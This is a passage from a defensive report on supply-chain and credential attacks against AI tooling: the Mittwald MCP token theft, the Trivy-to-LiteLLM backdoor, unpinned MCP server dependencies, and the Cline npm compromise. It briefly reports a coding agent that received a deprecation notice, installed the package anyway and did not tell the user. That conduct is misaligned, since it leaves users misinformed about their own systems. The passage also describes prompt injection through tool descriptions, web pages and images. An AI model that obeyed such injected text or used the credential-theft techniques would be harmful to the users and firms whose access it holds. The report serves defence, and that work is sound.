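The attacker exploited the flaw to read session tokens belonging to customers who had used the MCP server. A service issues a session token after login so that the user does not have to log in again at every step. David notes that a thief who holds one also gets past two-factor authentication, because the service has already checked the second factor. Each token gave access to mStudio with all of the customer's rights, in every project the customer could reach, even if the customer had wanted the assistant only to look something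 up.

The figure of 56 does not measure how many people the breach affected, because an agency may manage many projects, and each may hold a client's website, database and mail. Some of the affected clients have probably never heard of the MCP server, and Mittwald gave the agencies template letters to send them, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026). Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published customer data. It is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, so the extent of the theft is not public. As with Drift, no account reports that anyone's assistant received altered answers.

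The cause is also unclear. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the flaw may have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If it was in the libraries, other companies' servers built on them could have the same flaw. Mittwald had promised a detailed account for the following week but had not published it by 13 November. By then attackers had struck again, this time through a flaw in the company's website, and Mittwald said it had found no sign of access to its internal systems.

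Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. This is weak evidence, since an ordinary script is just as fast. Martin asked Mittwald to distinguish between AI tools and a script and got no immediate reply. KIberblick cites the same article for the claim that Mittwald could not tell them apart, which goes further than the article.

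### Scope, lifetime and place of use

These customers could not have fixed the flaw that exposed them, but they could have limited what an attacker could do with a stolen credential. How much they could limit it depended on the service that issued the credential.

| Limit | Drift | Smithery | Mittwald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Give Drift's Salesforce user fewer rights | Use a separate key for each server, with the fewest rights on offer | Connect through a user account that can open only one project |
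| Lifetime | Shorten sessions and cancel unused connections | Replace API keys regularly | Mainly in Mittwald's hands |
| Place of use | Accept the token only from Drift's addresses | Accept the key only from the server's addresses, if the issuer allows it | In Mittwald's hands, since it ran both the connector and the control panel |

Narrowing the scope would probably have helped Drift's customers most. A sales agent needs contact records and perhaps the list of open deals, but its need for support cases is less obvious. A customer who had withheld support cases would still have lost contact details, but the intruders would have had fewer places to find passwords. KIberblick similarly advises users of other providers' connectors to check whether they can restrict a token to single projects or to read-only access. Such restrictions can't remove the risk entirely, because a thief still gets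 whatever access the connector needs to do its job.

Many customers of MCP servers do not have these choices. The protocol's official guidance recommends OAuth, but GitGuardian found that most servers rely on static, long-lived API keys, which are harder to limit in scope and give a thief more time to use them. GitGuardian also says that OAuth can reduce the damage when customers configure it well, although the Drift case shows that OAuth alone does not prevent that damage.

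A short token lifetime helps most when a thief copies access tokens once and can't renew them. If each token lasts an hour and the connector obtained them at evenly spread times, the average stolen token has 30 minutes left. The Drift tokens were usable for at least 12 days, from 8 August until Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled them on 20 August. Google's advisory recommends shorter Salesforce sessions, but The Hacker News reports that the intruders also had refresh tokens, and a thief who can use a refresh token can start another session.

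Some services replace the refresh token at every use and treat a second use of the old one as a sign of theft. This can expose a thief when the thief and the connector both try to use the same token, but it is less useful against an intruder who stays inside the connector and reads new tokens as they arrive.

A brief theft can also leave lasting access behind. Mittwald cancelled every session token and blocked API keys as a precaution, but it still told customers to look for SSH users (remote login accounts on a server) that they had not created. Customers also had to replace the passwords for databases, mail and outside services stored in their projects. Someone with a full-rights token may need only a few minutes to create a new login or copy an old password, and neither expires with the token. Before relying on short token lifetimes, a customer should therefore make sure that the token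 cannot create credentials or read stored ones.

Restricting the network addresses from which a token works would have been a strong defence against the Drift intruders as they operated. Besides the 18 Tor addresses, Google's list contains one at the hosting company DigitalOcean and one at AWS. A rule that allowed only Drift's own servers would presumably have blocked all 20. A looser rule that allowed any AWS address, because Drift ran there, would have let one through. But if the intruders had known of the rule, they might have sent their queries from Drift's AWS environment, which they had already entered.

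OAuth also has extensions that tie a token to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Like address rules, these don't stop an attacker who controls the connector itself. A hijacked Smithery server would have made its requests from the expected address, with whatever keys it normally used.

All three limits protect the accounts that a connector can access. They do much less to protect a customer who acts on the connector's answers, because a hijacked server with a narrow, short-lived token can still return a false account number.

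## LiteLLM: a compromise that came from its own supplier

Like Drift's customers, users of LiteLLM lost their keys to intruders, but these intruders had first broken into one of LiteLLM's suppliers. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI that lets an application use many language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole credentials. They were able to do this because LiteLLM's build process ran a security scanner that they had compromised five days earlier.

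LiteLLM lets developers write every request in one format, which it translates for OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. Some developers build it into a single application as a library. Others run it as a proxy server for all of a firm's applications, so the firm operates its own router. Either way, LiteLLM needs a key for each provider, plus cloud credentials if it uses models on Amazon's or Google's cloud. With a proxy server, keys that would otherwise be spread across a dozen applications end up on one machine.

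*LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Sonatype, who point out that an attacker controlling such a package can collect those secrets without breaking into any provider. Even so, Trend Micro concludes that the attackers did not specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran the scanner, and its position made it unusually valuable to the attackers.

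### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The scanner was Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for checking software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the series of automated jobs that tests, packages and publishes each release. A pipeline that publishes to PyPI needs an upload token. It often keeps the token in an environment variable, a named setting that any program in the same job can read, including the scanner.

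Help Net Security attributes the attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025. Its report and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) give most of the sequence:

1. Aqua disclosed a first breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days rather than all at once. Aqua thinks the intruders may have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials.
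2. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub action (a ready-made build step) to malicious code, so a project that asked for an old version by its label got the new code.
3. From 20 March they spread a worm through npm. For each npm token it stole, the worm looked up which packages the token could publish, raised their version numbers, kept their original descriptions and republished them with malicious code. On 23 March the attackers also reached build steps and editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company.
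4. LiteLLM's pipeline fetched the malicious Trivy, which copied the pipeline's PyPI token.
5. On 24 March, from 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8.
6. On 27 March they published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

The theft of LiteLLM's token is the least certain step in the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the compromise came from Trivy and that the investigation is still active. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* states the Trivy origin as fact and places the theft on a GitHub build machine. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* instead credits a researcher with tracing the connection to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a different build service.

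The disagreement matters for preventing similar compromises. If LiteLLM used Trivy's GitHub action, requesting an older version by its label would probably not have helped, because the attackers had moved nearly all the labels. Naming an older version would have been enough if LiteLLM installed the scanner as an ordinary program. The second account is more likely. Snyk reports that the pipeline installed Trivy from a package repository without a fixed version, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes a build step that automatically downloaded the latest version.

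The scanner did not need the publishing token. LiteLLM could have scanned its code in one job and published it from another, which would have left much less for the malicious Trivy to steal. LiteLLM's replacement pipeline adds isolated environments and keeps releases more separate.

The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release jobs and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM, the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a firm could have reviewed the public code that morning, found nothing wrong, and still installed the backdoor from PyPI.

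### Code that ran whenever Python started

Both versions carried the same malicious program but started it differently. In 1.82.7 the attackers put it in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran when an application loaded that file. An application that used this version only as a library may not have run the program, but Datadog Security Labs advises defenders not to assume this without proof.

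Version 1.82.8 added a small ".pth" file. When Python starts, it reads every such file in the folder that holds its installed packages. These files usually list other folders where Python should look for packages, but Python also executes certain lines in them as code. The malicious program therefore started whenever a script ran on that Python installation, even one that only renamed photographs.

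The program gathered environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and build pipeline secrets. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security research group Unit 42 found that it read the variables that hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The program encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It then installed a background service that checked the attackers' server for further programs to run. On Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines, it tried to spread to the other machines in the group.

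This attack began with malicious code, which within moments gave the attackers a second route through stolen credentials. Such code inside a gateway could also have altered the models' answers, but these accounts describe only theft and remote control.

### Who received the malicious versions

LiteLLM's notice sorts its users by how they had installed the package, and CircleCI's *Reminder* to its own customers uses nearly the same categories.

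| How LiteLLM reached the user | Exposed on 24 March? |
|---|---|
| Direct installation or upgrade, with no fixed version | Yes, if it took place while the malicious versions were available |
| Installation as a transitive dependency, with no fixed version | Yes, perhaps without the user knowing that LiteLLM was there |
| Version fixed at 1.82.6 or earlier | No |
| LiteLLM's official Docker image | No, according to LiteLLM |
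| LiteLLM's hosted service, or installation from the source code on GitHub | No, according to LiteLLM |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version and so fetched the latest release. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. That is about 780 a minute, or 46% of LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700. The estimate is rough because it assumes that midday on a Tuesday is typical of the week and, like the postmark-mcp estimate, counts every download as an installation.

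Download counts can't show how many people received LiteLLM as a dependency of other software. LiteLLM lists agent frameworks, MCP servers and tools that coordinate language models as likely routes. The accounts office with the overdue invoices could have been exposed this way. If its email tool depended on LiteLLM and someone rebuilt the assistant at noon that day, the build would have fetched the backdoor. The firm's own list of components would have shown only an email tool. The firm would have had to search its machines for LiteLLM, because its developers, if asked, would have truthfully said they didn't use it.

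A Docker image is a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's notice confirms the report that its official Docker image was unaffected. It explains that the image fixes the versions of its dependencies and does not rely on the malicious PyPI packages. The second reason probably mattered more, because fixing LiteLLM's dependencies gives no protection against malicious code in LiteLLM itself. There may not have been an official image of either compromised version, since the newest one on the company's list of audited images is 1.82.3. Users who built their own image that day from the latest PyPI package were exposed.

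Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, also avoided the compromise. According to its notice, no malicious version was included in its images or in its constraint files, which list the exact package versions to install.

A project can also avoid a compromise by having fewer dependencies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* of May 2026 concerns another wave of attacks, in which attackers planted a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a model company. LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral's models without using that package, so it had nothing to remove.

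### Forty minutes or three hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads. Airflow gives a figure of about three hours in its notice. PyPI, which runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

The 40 minutes don't fit the rest of the timeline. Counted from the upload at 10:39 UTC, they would put the quarantine at about 11:19. But Integrity360 says that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the compromise about half an hour later, at 11:48, after a fault in the malware crashed one of their machines. PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

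The short figure may come from an early download count that covered only part of the period. Shi's AI Notebook, in *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and the "over 40 thousand" in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) could well be the same number rounded down. The long figure comes from Integrity360's quarantine time of 13:38 UTC, one minute short of three hours after the first upload. That is 27 minutes later than PyPI's figure implies, and PyPI is the better authority on its own quarantine.

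A firm that searched its records only for the 40 minutes would have missed nearly three quarters of the exposure. LiteLLM avoids this in its written advice by telling users to check everything they installed up to 16:00 UTC. But the scripts that volunteers contributed to the same notice stop at 12:44 by default, so they would miss a build that started at 13:00 and fetched the backdoor.

### What the August counts measured

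In August several security firms reported how many organisations the theft had exposed. CloudSEK (2026) said on 12 August that more than 2,500 organisations "may have been potentially affected". The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives more than 2,100 in its headline but CloudSEK's 2,500 in its text. Hudson Rock, which studies stolen credentials, counted 2,488 corporate domains, and CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives more than 2,000.

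These figures look like several analyses of one collection of files rather than independent measurements. CloudSEK worked from roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 "CI runner dumps" in it to the 2,488 domains, about 48 per domain. A runner is a machine that carries out build jobs, and a dump is what the malware copied from it. CyberInsider lists environment variables, cloud credentials, tokens and configuration files among the contents.

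"Exposed" therefore means the attackers' files include secrets that analysts linked to an organisation. The count doesn't show whether those secrets still worked or whether anyone used them. Hudson Rock told Cyber Security News that the data did not prove a completed intrusion at every organisation named, and The Hacker News warns that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims.

The headline of CloudSEK's press release wrongly described 434,000 files as 434,000 "software pipelines", and eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* repeated the error. A pipeline that runs every hour can produce many files in an afternoon, so there must be far fewer pipelines than files. The number of dumps is very close to PyPI's 119,000 downloads, probably by coincidence, since many downloads never reach a build machine.

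Some of the files may be unrelated to LiteLLM. CyberInsider describes the archive as associated with the TeamPCP campaign, and Datadog Security Labs found that the malicious Trivy build steps also copied the memory of GitHub's runners. An organisation that ran Trivy but never installed LiteLLM could be among the 2,488, so the total is better evidence about the whole campaign than about LiteLLM alone.

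### Victims with names

Few organisations have publicly reported losses. LiteLLM is one, as a customer of Trivy. OffSeq (2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models, disclosed a breach and was the campaign's first confirmed victim. The intruders used stolen credentials to enter Mercor's private network and took about four terabytes of data, including source code, user databases and identity documents. Credentials stolen from a build machine or a laptop can let intruders steal from the whole company in this way.

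OffSeq also mentions an investigation involving Databricks and a release of AstraZeneca data, but neither is a confirmation by the company involved. Hudson Rock connects the stolen secrets to breaches at S&P Global and Cisco. The claim that the thieves took 250 gigabytes from S&P Global comes from a ransomware group's own website, and such groups have a reason to exaggerate.

Only a handful of the organisations behind the 2,488 domains have been named, but others may also have been harmed. When an intruder logs in with a valid key, the victim may never learn where the key came from. Many other firms will have replaced their keys in time and had nothing to announce.

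### Why deleting the package did not end the harm

PyPI and LiteLLM deleted the two versions on the same afternoon, but this did not stop the background service on infected machines or cancel the stolen keys. CloudSEK, quoted in Business Standard, notes that copied credentials can stay usable for weeks or months after the package is removed. According to TechRadar, the problem was still unresolved nearly five months after the attack.

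LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. Datadog Security Labs also includes anything the machine could fetch on demand. So if a server held a key to a central password store, its owner has to replace the passwords in that store as well.

The order and speed with which a firm replaces stolen credentials also matter, as Aqua found in March. If an intruder has copied both a firm's publishing token and a key to the store where it keeps new tokens, and the firm replaces the token on Monday but the key only on Thursday, the intruder can read the new token in between, and the firm has gained almost nothing. Cancelling all the old credentials before issuing new ones is safer, but some services will stop working in the meantime, which is presumably why firms prefer to replace them one at a time.

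Thieves can make money directly from some of the stolen keys. Unit 42 describes "token jacking", in which they resell access to AI models through intermediaries, often at a steep discount, while the key's owner pays the bill. Unit 42 knows of companies that incurred millions of dollars in charges before they noticed.

Stolen tokens that can publish software do the most damage to other people. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers take these tokens from developers' machines and use them to compromise more packages, which collect more tokens. The cycle can continue with few successes, and the attackers needed only one to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. If only 1 in 10,000 of the 119,000 downloads had reached a machine with a token for another package (an invented rate, to show the scale), they would have gained about 12 new ways in. Datadog Security Labs therefore tells firms whose build pipelines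 were exposed to inspect what they have published since, as well as what they have installed.

### A second compromise in October

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October 2026, again because a credential still worked after it had been exposed. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), someone on the project committed a master key to a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the commit.

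The key gave access to an experimental LiteLLM platform that held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation. The attacker could use that token to change any of LiteLLM's repositories, and used it to run build jobs that stole tokens from two more engineers. The attacker then used one engineer's token to start a malicious release, version 1.107.0, and another's to approve it. Early reports, including Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), traced the GitHub tokens to the logs of an internal deployment. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that some of its first statements were inaccurate and that its later analysis replaces them.

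LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for releases, signed images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. LiteLLM had also followed PyPI's recommendation to use temporary publishing credentials instead of long-lived tokens like the one the attackers stole in March. But the October attacker did not need to steal a publishing credential, because the GitHub tokens gave control of the release pipeline. The team had also relaxed the laptop rule earlier that week so that two engineers could release daily fixes.

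LiteLLM had been able to reassure users of its official Docker image in March, but this time they were exposed. The image labelled "latest" contained the malicious build for more than two and a half hours. The malicious PyPI package was available for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Its code also ran whenever Python started, and it searched the proxy's database for model providers' keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, so replacing keys the next morning would have been too late.

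## The Corelight test: a pinned tool whose dependencies kept changing

Users who had pinned LiteLLM's version avoided the backdoor in March 2026, but pinning protects only the package it names. At the network security company Corelight, James Lagermann found an MCP server that had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named one exact release and nobody had edited it. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version in that time. These included the encryption library, a library for login tokens and the MCP software development kit, which implements the protocol.

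Zorz mentions no malicious package in any of the 15 sets, so the test shows an exposure, not an attack. The exposure was serious because code in any of a server's dependencies runs with that server's access, and this server ran on an administrator's workstation. In one week, the MCP servers there made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the system that collects security logs.

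### What the launcher fixed and what it fetched

The assistants on the workstation started their servers with uvx, a launcher made by the software company Astral. It downloads a Python package and runs it from a single line in the assistant's settings:

1. The line names a server and an exact release, and uvx fetches that release.
2. The package declares which other packages it needs, often as a range, such as "version 1.0 or later".
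3. uvx picks a version of each one, then does the same for their own dependencies. By default, according to Astral, it tries to pick the latest compatible version.
4. It installs everything in an environment, a separate folder for that tool, and keeps the folder in a cache so that the next start is faster.
5. Astral calls these environments disposable. If one is missing, uvx builds another, using whatever versions the registry offers that day.

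A project can publish a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package it uses, including transitive dependencies, usually with a hash for each file. One community server in the test had one, but uvx did not use it and instead selected versions of the server's roughly 60 dependencies from the declared version ranges at each rebuild.

This is normal behaviour for a Python launcher. *Pre-PEP*, a discussion among Python packaging developers, gives two reasons. Packages installed side by side often need the same third package, and two independently written lock files will rarely agree on its version. Loose version ranges also let users replace a vulnerable dependency without waiting for the maintainers. An Airflow maintainer in the discussion says the project therefore almost never sets an upper limit on a dependency's version, and that it publishes its constraint files separately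 for users who want the tested set.

The first reason hardly applies to uvx, which gives each tool its own environment. One participant calls lock files a sensible approach for launchers like uvx and expects these launchers to support them eventually, but says Python did not yet have a working way to ship an application as a lock file.

The same mechanism sometimes breaks a server visibly. Version 2.0.0 of the MCP SDK for Python removed a module that many servers loaded. Zuplo's *ModuleNotFoundError* (2026) explains that a server could fetch the new version because it or one of its dependencies accepted any version from 1.0.0 upwards. The server then crashed at startup. A malicious release that kept the module working would have arrived the same way, without a crash to alert anyone.

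### Version pins and hash pins

Corelight's settings identified some servers by a release tag, some by a PyPI version and some by a Git commit (a recorded state of the source code, identified by a hash). These identifiers differ in how well they protect against changed code. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, a guide published by Astral (Schütze, 2026), notes that GitHub lets a project's owner move a tag to different code, as the Trivy attackers did. PyPI also allows a publisher to add files to an existing release for 14 days. A hash fixes the contents, so an installer that checks it will reject an altered file even if someone has broken into the registry.

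| What the user fixes | Can the tool's own code change? | Can its dependencies change? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name | Yes | Yes |
| A release tag on GitHub | Yes, if someone moves the tag | Yes |
| A version on PyPI | Possibly, if someone adds a file within 14 days | Yes |
| A Git commit | No | Yes |
| A Git commit, installed from a lock file with hashes | No | No |

The last column assumes that the package declares its dependencies as ranges. Schütze also assumes that the user has vetted the locked versions or trusts them. Otherwise a lock file can preserve a backdoor, as pinning postmark-mcp after the backdoor was added would have done.

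### How often a bad release could get in

The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from the cache. The cache held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every couple of days. This was probably the server with 15 sets of dependencies. If so, four of the rebuilds repeated an earlier set.

Nineteen builds in five weeks is one every 44 hours. PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM versions for 2 hours and 32 minutes. If one of this server's dependencies had been hijacked for that long, and the timing of rebuilds was unrelated to the attack, the chance of a rebuild during the attack would have been 2.5 ÷ 44, or about 6%. Among 1,000 workstations rebuilding at the same rate, about 57 would have fetched the bad version, assuming the declared version range allowed it.

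Caching lowers this risk considerably. A launcher that fetched everything at each of the 162 starts would have done so about once an hour on average, and would probably have downloaded the bad version unless the assistant was idle during the attack. But caching can also prolong an infection. A workstation that downloaded the bad version could have kept starting it for almost two days, long after PyPI had deleted it.

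Attackers have already compromised indirect dependencies of MCP servers. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes malicious versions of 18 npm packages, including debug and chalk, designed to steal cryptocurrency. The packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP SDK for TypeScript, so the attack exposed server authors who had never chosen any of them, as well as their users.

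### Thirty-five servers, and five frozen ones

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies afresh from a public registry, some at every launch and others only when someone installed the server or built an image. These exposures are quite different, but Zorz does not say how many servers fell into each group.

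The review is good evidence that the problem extends beyond one server, but Corelight did not pick the 35 servers at random, so the 66% figure does not estimate how common the problem is among MCP servers in general. The figure of 15 sets comes from one workstation at one company. Lagermann says that every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with the problem, but he does not say how many administrators he talked to. He notified the affected maintainers or catalogues. As a result, one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents changed its security reviews, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

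To test a remedy, Corelight froze five servers. For each one, the team chose a commit, installed the packages once from a lock file with hashes, switched off update checks, and started the server directly instead of through the launcher. Over the next two weeks the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages still matched the list from installation day. At one rebuild every 44 hours, five unfrozen servers would have been rebuilt about 38 times in total over the same period. This result was expected, since a frozen server has no step that fetches packages, but it shows that administrators can use the method in daily work.

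Freezing a tool also works only if the agent enforces the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw in four major coding agents that let a malicious plugin replace a trusted one even when the user had pinned a commit. Users had to update the agent itself to fix the flaw.

### The cost of standing still

Freezing a server also preserves its existing flaws. On the day Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched, including some that mattered for security, evidently because the project's lock file was out of date.

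TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* describes three flaws that Anthropic fixed in December 2025. Researchers at the security startup Cyata had combined the Git server with a second server that reads and writes files, and used the pair to run code of their choice. Anyone who pinned the Git server in November 2025 and hasn't updated it since would still have the flaws.

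Lagermann recommends updating frozen servers often and deliberately, and he advises users to follow each maintainer's recommendation. The servers he maintains are checked for vulnerabilities every night and, if any are found, updated the next morning with a log of the changes. To keep updates small, users can run a command documented by Astral that upgrades one package in a lock file and leaves the others unchanged. This lets them take one security fix without accepting 40 new versions.

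A nightly check of this kind finds flaws that somebody has already reported. It can't recognise a release that an attacker hijacked an hour ago, and a hurried update may fetch one. Some teams wait before installing anything new, and others read the changes first. Docker, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, pins each server to a commit and puts every update through a separate review. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, look for risky or malicious changes, and a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that the agents can't be fully trusted, because they are reading untrusted code.

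Freezing a server takes continuing work, which is probably why so many recommended installations leave it out. An administrator who freezes ten servers has to manage ten update schedules that the launcher used to handle.

### Servers recalled from training data

Scheduling updates doesn't help if nobody maintains the server. In November 2026 Glow Labs, the research group at Glow Security, reported that coding agents were installing unmaintained servers on developers' machines. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* gives the example of a developer who asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent installed an older reference server from Anthropic. That server's repository has a notice that it will get no more security updates.

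Glow Labs reviewed only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently supplied the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Because the sample excluded all other sessions, the study explains the mistake but doesn't show how common it is.

The explanation itself is plausible. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same problem with other developer tools. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and forum answers in the training data, while its replacement has six months of documentation and a few announcements. Telling the agent to look up a package first may not be enough. In one session the agent checked npm, received a deprecation notice, and installed the package anyway without telling the user.

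Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hostile text on a page could lead the agent to start any program on the machine instead of the browser, even though the developer had approved only browsing. Nobody is known to have exploited it. The maintainers closed the report because they had archived the server in May 2025, though they said they would consider a deprecation warning on npm.

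The packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. As with postmark-mcp, the download count doesn't show how many people use the packages, but high downloads make them hard to withdraw. npm does not let owners remove a package if it has several owners, if another public package depends on it, or if it had 300 or more downloads in the previous week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week.

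An abandoned server's own code stays the same, flaws included, but a launcher such as npx (the npm counterpart of uvx) can still fetch new versions of the packages the server depends on. Users are left with the old flaws and are still exposed to changes in those dependencies. Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen points out that many coding agents already let a security program inspect an action before it runs, so a firm could block these packages now, without waiting for new models or for the owners to fix the code.

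### What a bill of materials lists

When a package turns out to be malicious, a firm needs to know where it runs. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to show this by listing a program's components, their versions and the dependencies between them in machine-readable form. Hao and Tan (2026) explain in *MCP Pitfall Lab* that firms use SBOMs to manage vulnerabilities, check licences and assess vendors. Versions for AI systems, called ML-BOMs or AI-SBOMs, add models, datasets, prompts, AI frameworks and the settings a model runs with.

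These lists normally describe a product that somebody has built. A tool that an agent starts through npx or uvx arrives later, on one person's machine, and is not part of any of the firm's products. Help Net Security explains why the usual automatic checks also miss it. Scanners for vulnerable dependencies read a project's dependency file, which doesn't list the tool. The inventory of installed software records no new application. Security software on the machine detects only a trusted program fetching a public package, which is routine on developers' machines.

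Idan Dardikman, Koi's technology chief, goes further, and is quoted by ReversingLabs as saying that MCP servers don't appear in any asset inventory. That is a little too strong, since a firm can collect its assistants' configuration files and read the server names from them. On the Corelight workstation, this would have produced an accurate list of servers, but the server with 15 different sets of packages beneath it would have appeared with a single, correct version number.

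An SBOM from the server's author might not have helped either. If it was made from the project's lock file, it would have listed the packages that the author tested, but uvx installed others. A signed build record for the server has the same limitation, because it covers how the author built the server but not what a launcher adds afterwards. For a tool that rebuilds itself every two days, an accurate list has to come from the machine where it runs.

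BlueRock, a security company, released a free sensor in 2026 that makes such a list for servers written in Python. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026), it records every module a server loads, including transitive dependencies, along with the file's hash and, where available, the package version. If Corelight's server had run under the sensor, the log would have shown the dependency changes as they happened. After another compromise like LiteLLM's, a firm could search these logs for the bad version. The sensor covers only servers that somebody starts through it, so it would probably miss one that an agent installed on its own. The free version does not block anything.

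### Recording what a tool can do

Even a complete list of packages omits much of what makes a tool dangerous to an agent. The adding tool in Invariant Labs' experiment needed no suspicious package, only a description that contained instructions. Hao and Tan therefore propose a "Semantic MCP-BOM", which records the packages along with each tool's description, parameters and capabilities.

The entry for the email tool in the accounts office would contain the full text that the model reads. It would mark the recipient field as high-risk and note whether the server restricts it to approved addresses. It would classify the tool as a sink, meaning that data can leave through it, and the invoice connector as a source of protected data. It would also state whether the server logs its actions. A reviewer could then see before installation that an agent able to read every invoice could also send one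 to any address.

Hao and Tan tested the idea on email, document and cryptocurrency workflows. They defined six common developer mistakes and checked whether the record alone revealed them. For four, including instructions in a description and unrestricted recipient fields, the checks scored 0.727 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention but not to approve tools automatically. After the researchers hardened the servers, findings fell from 27 to 16.

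The other two mistakes are passing data from a source to a sink without checking it and letting text in an image influence a later tool call. Both depend on what the agent does with several tools together, so finding them requires a log of the actual calls, not just a fixed record. Attacks through images succeeded most often in the experiments, in 38.7% of runs, compared with 31.9% overall.

A semantic record, like a stored hash of the description, would reveal a change to the description but not a change made only to the code, as happened with postmark-mcp.

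### The tool on someone else's server

Both kinds of record are weakest for hosted tools. OX Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publisher controlled, so outsiders, including the firms that relied on them, could not verify the code. The article does not make clear whether this figure covers all the servers in the study or only those OX had flagged as suspicious.

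The accounts office can list its invoice connector by name, web address, tool descriptions and parameters. The connector's operator may also use uvx, and may have run 15 different sets of packages since the firm approved the connector. An intruder may have replaced the code entirely, as GitGuardian showed was possible at Smithery. Neither change would have to alter any field in the firm's entry. The operator could supply an SBOM, but the firm can't compare it with the program that answers its requests.

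## Cline and the Claude Code extension: what build records prove

A lock file with hashes limits which files an installer will accept, but someone still has to decide whether those files are genuine. A build attestation, a signed record of the source code and build job behind a package file, helps with that decision. In February 2026, attackers stole a publishing token and used it to distribute an altered version of Cline, a coding tool. In October, attackers distributed an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension by writing to a marketplace's cache. Build attestations could have exposed both altered versions, but only if the makers had published them and someone had checked them before running the code.

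### An unwanted agent in Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. Cline's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, reports a single change, an added install script. Anyone who installed version 2.3.0 also got the latest release of OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent that people run on their own machines.

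The release was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads reached real machines. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. The intruder could have done far more harm, since an install script can run any program with the user's rights. Nobody has explained why the intruder chose OpenClaw.

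Cline cancelled the token, released a clean version 2.4.0 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated. Its extensions for code editors were not affected.

### The bot that sorted Cline's issues

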